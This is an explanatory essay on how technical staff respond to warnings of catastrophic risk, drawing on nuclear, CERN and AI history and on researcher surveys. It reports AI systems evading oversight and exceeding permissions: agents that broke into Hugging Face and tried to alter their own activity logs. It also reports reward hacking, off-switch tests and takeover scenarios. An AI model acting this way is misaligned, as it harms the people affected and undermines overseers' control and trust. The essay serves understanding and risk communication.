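# How Engineers Receive Safety Warnings, and How to Explain Existential Risk to Technical Staff

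## The staff, the people who warn them, and the risk in question

Engineers and scientists who build a powerful technology often hear from strangers or their own leaders that it could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear physicists faced such warnings in the 1940s and molecular biologists in the 1970s. In artificial intelligence (AI), the warning is that systems more capable than people could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction.

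Many of the people who lead AI development have endorsed that warning. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable general AI models. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, also signed.

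The existential risk from AI came to the attention of a far larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Coxon's posts were viewed more than 100 million times. The idea was already mostly familiar to technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who design, train, test, build or run AI systems. Their response is still unusually important because they can change the systems and can see weaknesses in the argument better than most people can.

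### The risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) and contrasted it with disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a world war with conventional weapons. A risk can be existential even if nobody dies. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* describes a future of "enfeeblement", in which people gradually hand over control to machines until they can no longer decide, or even understand, where they are heading.

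The word "existential" causes trouble because people also use it for any large upheaval. Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in early 2026 that he finally felt the existential threat of AI. He went on to ask what would be left for humans to do, according to The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*. Losing work and purpose may be a grave harm, but it meets Bostrom's definition only if the loss is drastic and permanent.

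A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), Coxon responded to the objection that people could simply turn such a system off by describing one that could hack into any device on the planet, do biology beyond the reach of today's scientists and control every robot at once.

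The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. The standard example is a machine whose only task is to make paper clips. In Brumfiel's version (*What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, 2026), the machine starts with a small factory, then mines huge quantities of iron ore, and finally removes the humans who try to shut it down. Brumfiel concedes that the scenario sounds silly.

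A real case occurred in July 2026, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to work on tests of hacking skill, each in isolation from the others. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recount how agents, without being told to, coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. The agents were far from superintelligent. The episode is evidence that what a system does can differ from what its designers want, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

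In an intelligence explosion, AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, faster each time. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the work of AI research, progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. That holds only if the returns to research effort stay at the levels estimated from past data and no other bottleneck appears. They list several possible bottlenecks: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs that last three months or more.

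The full warning is that an intelligence explosion will produce superintelligence before anybody has solved the alignment problem, and humanity will permanently lose control. A reasonable person can accept one step and reject the next. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says the biggest danger is control of AI by a few. Other critics doubt that current training methods can produce even human-level intelligence.

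### Three audiences

The label "AI people" is too broad for anyone who plans to explain this argument, because people in different jobs can see and change different things.

Thousands of researchers train frontier models. They see results before the public does, and they decide what a model learns from and which tests it must pass. Telling them that AI might be dangerous gives them no new information. After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a company chat that it was "what we've all been saying", according to *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* in The Straits Times. The article is a New York Times report based on accounts from a dozen employees at several companies.

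Engineers who build products and infrastructure around the models work inside and outside frontier companies. They write the software that serves a model to customers, connects it to other programs, or confines it during a test. They have little say over what the model learns but a great deal over its permissions and logs. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* describes an engineer working on a small scale, Jonathan Liu, whom Kaste met at a demonstration night in San Francisco in 2025. Liu had built an AI agent that picked matches for its users on the dating app Hinge, and he closed it after Hinge began banning those users.

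Software engineers elsewhere maintain payment systems, hospital records or games. They hear about existential risk from the news, like everybody else, but they have firm opinions, often based on experience, about what software can and cannot do. They have influence mainly through what their employers buy and connect to, and through where they choose to work next.

University researchers in machine learning don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They may understand the methods as well as anyone at OpenAI but have no part in training frontier models, so a survey of professors may not reflect what staff at a frontier company think.

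Opinion varies widely among people with similar jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, sees no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian retelling of a BBC report, gives Fraser's view and that of a former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there and thought Coxon's fears were exaggerated because they lacked detail and evidence. Fraser's objection counts against the claim that catastrophe is certain, but it barely affects Hubinger's estimate, since a one-in-ten danger does not require inevitability.

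### Three sources of warning

Some warnings come from outside the profession. In mid-September 2026, politicians, celebrities and religious leaders met in Washington for what they called the Pro-Human Assembly. Brumfiel reported that Senator Bernie Sanders spoke about AI escaping human control, and that Steve Bannon, a political ally of President Trump, spoke about the arrogance of the people who build it.

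People outside the company may know the field well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has warned about superintelligence for well over a decade. Its president, Nate Soares, spent about ten years trying to make AI go well before he began campaigning for a halt.

Senior figures have high standing in the field or authority in the organisation, such as prize-winning scientists, chief executives and board members. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay in September 2026 calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, wrote that nobody is prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Staff who read such warnings also read the company's plans, which come from the same leaders. The Straits Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI intended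 to sell shares to the public within the next year.

The three categories overlap. Hinton is both a senior figure in the field and an outsider to every frontier company. Coxon fit none of the categories while he was an ordinary colleague at Anthropic, but he became an outsider the day he resigned. One former colleague wrote approvingly that he had taken "the group chat public".

Listeners can easily dismiss a senator as ignorant of the technology and a campaigner as someone who has built a career on alarm. Ghaffary notes that people have often dismissed executives' predictions of doom as marketing for their products or as a bid for regulation that favours large firms. Such suspicions affect how much a listener should trust a speaker's word, but they are irrelevant to an argument he can check for himself.

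### Hearing, belief, priority, action

A warning works when a person hears it, believes it, gives it priority over other work, and acts on it. People drop out at every stage, and what helps at one stage often doesn't help at another.

Hearing a warning means understanding its claim. Someone who has seen a hundred headlines about killer AI but cannot say why a machine might resist shutdown has not heard the warning in any useful sense. Belief comes in degrees, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% expects to survive but still holds a belief with large consequences. Someone who weighs the argument and rejects it leaves the sequence at this stage, perhaps with good reason.

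Giving a risk priority means spending hours and money on it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote when he left in early 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". Whole companies have the same difficulty. Some fear that agreeing with rivals to slow down would breach competition law, and that Chinese firms would overtake them.

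Action has to address the risk itself. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, told Kaste that he had put off risky surgery for a potentially fatal brain condition because he expects superhuman AI either to end civilisation within a few years or to offer him a safer treatment. He has acted on his belief, but this has not reduced the danger from AI. Much the same is true of the AI workers in an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, who expect enormous disruption and want a financial stake before it arrives.

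Here is an invented example of an engineer who stops at priority. She works at a frontier AI company and maintains the isolated environments in which agents run their tests. She read about the Hugging Face break-in, followed the argument behind the alarm, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%. She also knows that the logs of the agents' activity should be moved, because agents can write to the storage that holds them, so an agent could in principle alter its own record. The move would take two weeks. At the planning meeting she ranks it below a launch that customers are waiting for and a project to halve start-up times, because her manager will ask about both. The move slips to the next quarter, and then to the one after.

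She has heard the warning and believes it, so another lecture on probability would not get her to move the logs. Nobody has made them her responsibility, her performance review rewards the launch, and she cannot tell how much the work would matter. Its value could vary widely, even by a rough estimate. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. If moving the logs cut that risk by one part in a million, it would save 800 lives on average and belong at the top of her list. If another team would have caught the flaw anyway, it would save none. She can't measure which is closer to the truth, but she can see start-up time on a dashboard.

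Liu stopped at the same stage for a different reason. He told Kaste that he put the probability of doom at around 50%, five times the invented engineer's figure, and that he was smiling "because there's nothing we can do about it". He would need evidence that something can be done, whereas the engineer needs an owner for the task and two free weeks.

People who accept the risk and stay in the job may still be acting on it. According to NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It*, they keep building AI because they judge the benefits larger, think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, or expect a less careful rival to get there first. The last reason can excuse almost anything. Coxon compared it to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, which each bearer takes up to keep it from somebody worse. Still, Hubinger leads research at Anthropic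 on how to steer and control future systems, which is action by any reasonable standard. Coxon also acted by resigning, as did the more than 1,000 staff who signed a petition in July 2026 for a way to slow AI development, though signing required much less of each person.

### What counts as success

Communication succeeds when staff hold beliefs that fit the evidence and can act on them. The evidence on existential risk is incomplete, so beliefs that fit it will be qualified. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, yet they call the evidence for such an explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed. An engineer who leaves a talk certain that the explosion is coming, or certain that it cannot happen, has therefore learned something false. A talk has served an engineer well if they can state the argument, point to the step that fails and say why,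 even if the speaker hoped to persuade them.

Of the two, speakers more often neglect the ability to act. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, faulted Coxon for not saying what anyone was supposed to do about the danger. That is a fair complaint about a warning to the general public and a more serious one about a warning to engineers, who could do something specific if they knew what it was.

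Agreement is a poor measure, though organisers will be tempted to use it because it is easy to count. Part of the problem is that people agree with things they have not examined. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Some of the others may have known the idea under another name, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many agreed without knowing the argument.

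People who say they agree about AI risk are also agreeing with different claims. Amodei's widely repeated 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction, while Hubinger's figure is the chance that every human dies. A person can endorse the 2023 statement, which says reducing the risk should be a *global* priority, and think that work is a job for governments.

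Other people's opinions also sway engineers, toward either calm or worry. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) is an AI researcher's account of knowing the arguments for years and assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for their calm. After a decade in the field, the researcher attributed that calm mainly to culture and history. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most people had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. By September 2026, other people's opinions were pushing toward worry instead. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that fear of seeming alarmist had long kept people quiet, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". A company that polled its engineers in August and again at the end of September might have found a sharp rise in agreement, even among those who had learned little about AI in between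 beyond the fact that their colleagues were worried too.

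## How engineers and scientists answered earlier warnings

Researchers who take their colleagues' calm as evidence against a warning assume that someone in the field once examined it and found it wrong. Sometimes someone did, but in other cases the profession responded more to the person giving the warning than to the claim.

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists mark the limits of their field and so settle who may speak for it. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and tied to observed facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and indifferent to practical gain when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were partly true, and each helped science win authority or money from a rival. Gieryn thought scientists also draw such boundaries to keep other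 people from controlling their work. A safety warning threatens scientists' control over their work, because heeding it may mean letting someone else decide whether an experiment goes ahead.

If boundary work explains how professions answer warnings, we would expect them to listen to their own members and dismiss outsiders, regardless of how good the arguments are.

### Los Alamos and the atmosphere

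In 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, immediately reported the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview with Horgan, published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

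Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos for a fuller treatment. Hot air gains energy from fusion and loses it as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin therefore defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Ignition requires a factor below 1. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the three found that losses always exceeded production. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that favoured ignition. In the more pessimistic of their two calculations, nuclei reacted whenever they touched.

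They still wanted more work done because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Their report dates from 1946, the year after the first bomb test. Bethe remembered the question as closed before the test, but Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody could yet call ignition impossible, because there was no data on the reactions.

Bethe (1946) explained to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why an atomic bomb would not ignite the air or sea. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to roughly 1 million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even in a star, the likeliest reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. Many scientists had written to ask why, if the reactions are so slow, a star keeps burning but the sea would not. Bethe answered that heat escapes from the sun's interior very slowly, whereas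 a small hot region in water loses its heat almost at once. He admitted that the comparison with stars rested on theory about their interiors, so he used it only to support the main calculation. He also wanted a fresh analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb.

That was a sensible condition. In 1954 the highly competent designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The air did not ignite. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had built an accelerator to measure the reactions that might ignite it, and they found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, what they were for.

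The fear also persisted because the report stayed classified until 1979. According to Bethe, even Compton had not seen the calculations. In 1959 Compton discussed the episode with the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, so it changed by a factor of nine in the retelling.

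When the physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Ignition was "not a matter of probabilities", he wrote in a passage reproduced by Inverse, but simply impossible. He had been more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In 1991 he laughed and called the idea absolute nonsense. Bethe had done the calculations and was right to reject the warning, though someone who heard only the laughter could have mistaken it for contempt.

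### Wiener's genie and Samuel's program

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence was a checkers program developed at IBM. The program scored positions on factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and it adjusted the weight of each factor based on earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

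Wiener worried mainly about speed. People may eventually understand a machine's behaviour, but the machine can finish its task long before they do. By then criticism is useless, just as it is useless for a driver to brake after hitting a wall.

Speed is especially dangerous when the machine has the wrong purpose. Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped making bottles. Wiener compared such machines to magic in folk tales that grants wishes literally, as when a wish for £200 comes true as compensation for a son's death. A military machine would have to learn from war games, because enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the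 country.

He also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave can't be completely both. He thought machines would come closer to dominating people as they grew more capable.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had programmed the checkers machine, answered in *Science* that September with an article that repeated Wiener's title and added "A Refutation". According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from those by rules the programmer wrote, and that the machine can do nothing until somebody has told it how to proceed.

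Samuel had the better argument about slavery. A slave has desires of his own before his master gives him any orders, and Wiener did not explain how a program would acquire them. But the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will, simply by doing what he specified. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could easily include some that the programmer did not foresee and would have forbidden. Samuel's knowledge of the checkers program qualified him to judge whether it had a mind of its own, but not whether every future owner would specify the right purpose.

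Later sceptics have made a similar reply. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes one who compares intelligent machines to a falling rock, which is neither moral nor immoral. But a falling rock can still injure people, so the comparison does not show that the machines are safe.

Events seemed to favour Samuel for decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". His program won a much-publicised game against Robert Nealey the same year, but later accounts exaggerated the achievement, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The best-known evidence of machine superiority was therefore weaker than the public thought. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) concluded that Wiener's fears had been "largely unjustified" and had become almost paranoid.

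Those comments also contain a point in Wiener's favour, though Samuel may not have intended it. In 1952 Wiener had been complacent because he thought computers would always be far less complex than brains. Samuel noted that Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones. The forecast in Wiener's 1960 article was more accurate. His friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, earned a master's rating in 1983.

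Wiener's argument about purpose has also lasted. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, credits him with tracing the danger to the difficulty of matching a machine's purpose to what people actually prefer. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Samuel could still have said that the agents' aims derived from the ones their designers gave them. Wiener would have agreed, since he worried that the aims designers give a machine might not match what people want.

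Neither man proposed an experiment, though Samuel's program was well suited to one. Samuel could have given it a slightly wrong rule for scoring a game and watched what it learned. Wiener asked people to use their imagination. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he blamed the danger on "intellectual laziness". That may have been fair, but it gave engineers nothing specific to do.

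### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Some speculative theories implied that the collisions could create microscopic black holes. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a writer, asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the project. Otto Rössler, a German chemist, took his objections to the European Court of Human Rights. All three feared that such a black hole might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

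Some physicists were disdainful, including Brian Cox, who worked on one of the Large Hadron Collider's experiments and crudely insulted people who thought it would destroy the world. But physicists had proposed that the collider might make black holes, and some hoped to see them, so CERN could hardly call the idea absurd. In June 2008, five physicists published a safety report for CERN.

Physicists expected any black hole the collider produced to evaporate immediately, through a process Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. They also argued that cosmic rays, many with more energy than the collider's collisions, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, so the collisions should be safe even if Hawking's prediction was wrong.

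Critics reasonably objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the planet at close to the speed of light, whereas two beams colliding head-on might produce one slow enough for gravity to trap. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are so dense that they would stop even a fast-moving black hole of the kind that could threaten the Earth. Some that astronomers can see have survived for a very long time, so dangerous black holes either don't form or grow too slowly to matter.

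The court in Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the physics. Collisions began in 2009 without disaster. That outcome alone is weak evidence for the safety argument, since even a reckless experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would almost certainly have ended the same way. The better reason to think the critics were wrong is that physicists had answered their strongest objection before the machine ran.

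Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, raised a different objection in a paper called *Probing the Improbable*. They did not claim to have found a mistake in CERN's physics. They asked what a very small probability is worth if the argument behind it might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

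A safety report usually gives only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning holds. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such report in a thousand has a fatal flaw, and that the risk would be one in ten thousand if this one did. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. An argument can fail because its theory is false, because its model leaves something out, as happened with the 1954 bomb test, or because someone made an arithmetic error.

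The weak point of this reasoning is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to measure. A mistake in a proof that black holes are harmless does not make dangerous ones likely, and a critic can get an alarming total by choosing a large value. Still, the formula shows why CERN was right to offer several arguments. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments that share assumptions are more likely to fail together.

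Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg were outsiders to particle physics, but they were able to find a real gap because they were asking how far to trust an argument. Particle physicists have no special authority on that question.

### Advanced AI, from Joy to Hinton

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might be able to copy themselves, so that, unlike a bomb, one machine could become many. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 and could run robots as intelligent as people. He wanted researchers to abandon the most dangerous lines of work.

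John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid replied that Joy had left society out of his forecast. They pointed out that genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until the public and governments resisted it. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, attacked the idea of tiny robots that build things atom by atom. He argued that the robots' fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Other chemists could check that claim. Smalley also accused Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised such robots, of frightening children, which added nothing to the chemical argument. No self-copying nanorobots exist a quarter of a century later.

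Joy's fear of intelligent robots did not get an equally specific reply. He had given engineers little to answer, because he extrapolated the growth in computing power but did not say what kind of program would turn it into intelligence.

Bostrom, a philosopher, set out the case in much more detail in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had already compared developing AI to summoning a demon. None of the three was an AI researcher. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars.

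Ng meant by his joke that the danger was remote, which was a defensible view of the systems of 2015. He also implied that nobody could usefully work on it yet, which researchers could test by trying. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thought the comparison was wrong. In his version, humanity is already planning to move to Mars and nobody has considered what people will breathe there.

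In June 2016 six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase while moving a box, because its objective didn't mention the vase. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision. While trying out new ways to clean, it might put a wet mop into an electrical socket. They also asked how a robot could learn from a supervisor who has little time to check its work, and how it should behave in surroundings unlike those it trained in. They wrote that people could work productively on accidents without accepting extreme scenarios about superintelligence.

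Engineers could test these problems on ordinary computers. Later that year OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, so the program steered the boat in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Wiener had warned that a war machine might pursue a victory on points in the same way, though here the result was harmless.

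In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a set of small grid-shaped worlds to measure such failures. One tested whether a program would disable its own off-switch, and another whether it would do needless damage on the way to its goal. They ran two well-known learning methods and found that neither performed satisfactorily. The results showed that some of the old worries described real behaviour in simple programs, but not whether that behaviour would persist, or become catastrophic, in far more capable ones.

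Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect the company. He had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He gave a technical reason for changing his mind, which was that identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything they learn, whereas people can pass on what they know only slowly. Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

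Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagreed with both of them. He told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that language models could not plan or understand the physical world, and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He said engineers would make AI safe gradually, as they had done with jet engines. The comparison holds only if early failures are small enough to learn from, and the people giving the warning doubt that they will be.

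### Does boundary work explain the replies?

Boundary work explains the tone of the replies fairly well. Teller was a member of the group at Berkeley, and Oppenheimer went to see Compton because of what Teller had said. Wagner got a safety report from CERN and also a lot of mockery. Ng's responses offer the clearest comparison. In 2015 he answered people outside AI research with a joke. In June 2023 he discussed catastrophic risk with Hinton, and they agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on it. Hinton's standing surely helped, but AI had also improved enormously in those eight years, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change was due to the speaker and how much to the evidence.

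Machine-learning researchers took up *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* more readily than they had Bostrom's book, but here too it is hard to tell whether the source or the content made the difference. A sociologist could say that the profession accepted a warning from its own members that it had refused from a philosopher. But the paper also made a different claim, leaving out extinction and describing faults that a graduate student could reproduce in a week. Controlled experiments in which people hear identical criticism from different speakers are better suited to separating these explanations (see "Choosing who delivers the warning").

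Boundary work is much worse at explaining which warnings the experts finally rejected. Teller was an insider, and his colleagues rejected his idea because the calculations went against it. Bethe gave the same kind of reasons to strangers who wrote him letters. At CERN, the critics' best objection, that a slow black hole might stay in the Earth, received a serious answer even though it helped people who wanted to shut down the collider. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, so if standing decided the matter, LeCun should have given way to the other two, or they to him.

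Samuel is the hardest case to classify. He addressed Wiener's argument, and he knew the machine better than Wiener did. But he treated a question about what people will ask machines to do as a question about how the machine works, which was his area of expertise. He may have done so sincerely. Technical staff can make the same mistake when they answer the part of a warning they understand best and believe they have answered all of it.

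### What made a warning answerable

Teller's warning was easy to answer because he said how the catastrophe would happen. Nitrogen would fuse and heat the nitrogen around it until that fused too, so a physicist could look for a step that failed. Hawking's remark to the BBC described no such steps, so listeners could find it plausible or silly but could not calculate anything from it. Bostrom's book did describe steps, though many of them involved machines that nobody knew how to build.

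A mechanism is little help if nobody can test it, and whether the arguments for AI risk can be tested is still one of the main disputes about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that traces arguments about AI risk to their underlying disagreements, compares Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Andreessen claims that the arguments for existential risk contain nothing testable. Yudkowsky describes a specific moment at which an AI becomes able to escape human control, and the study classes his scenario as testable. Both have a point, because an escape would test Yudkowsky's claim, but if he is right, nobody would survive to use the result. Wiener had seen the same difficulty with nuclear war.

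Researchers can test parts of the claim on weaker systems, as OpenAI and DeepMind did, but then they have to extrapolate. Bethe trusted his calculation partly because a bomb's effect on the air involved lower energies than physicists normally used in the laboratory, where their theory had been confirmed repeatedly. He warned against extrapolating to higher energies, where new phenomena would certainly appear. Arguments about superintelligence all require extrapolating upward, from the systems people have studied to far more capable ones. This weakens confident predictions of doom about as much as it weakens LeCun's confidence that gradual improvement will be enough.

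Somebody also has to be responsible for finding the answer. Teller assigned the ignition problem to Konopinski, and CERN had a safety group that had to deliver a report. In both cases, the people assessing the risk worked for, or closely with, the project they were judging, which is a reason to be suspicious of their conclusions. CERN reduced this suspicion by publishing the argument so that critics could look for mistakes. Los Alamos kept its report secret, and Bethe was still answering questions about ignition in 1991.

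For a long time AI had no equivalent. In 1970 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed an association to study machines more intelligent than people. He already had an answer for people who said they would just switch such a machine off. He said it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. He hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. The timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) runs to 1993 and includes no such association. MIRI began in 2000 under another name, and its original aim was to build advanced AI sooner.

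## Finding out what technical staff already believe

AI researchers are less divided into two camps than public arguments between people like Hinton and LeCun suggest. Surveys find plenty of opinion in between, and many individuals who hold views from both sides. Most of the surveys went to published researchers, so they are a weaker guide to what staff at frontier companies believe and hardly any guide to what ordinary software engineers believe.

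### Researchers who publish

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth survey, published in September 2026 but based on answers from December 2024. The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

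Each edition asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could take over every occupation. The table gives the year in which the respondents' combined forecast reaches 50%. Most of the figures before 2024 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) and AI Impacts' earlier reports.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
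|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest dates in the last two columns, 2042 and 2098, are 56 years apart. They ought to be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task could do any job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps a question about occupations makes people think of judges and surgeons, and of the customers and laws that keep them in work. A speaker who quotes only 2042 is leaving out half the result.

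The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve through those points and combine hundreds of curves into one. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The trend is more trustworthy than any single date, because both forecasts have moved years or decades closer since 2022. The date for every task moved most between 2022 and 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

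Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

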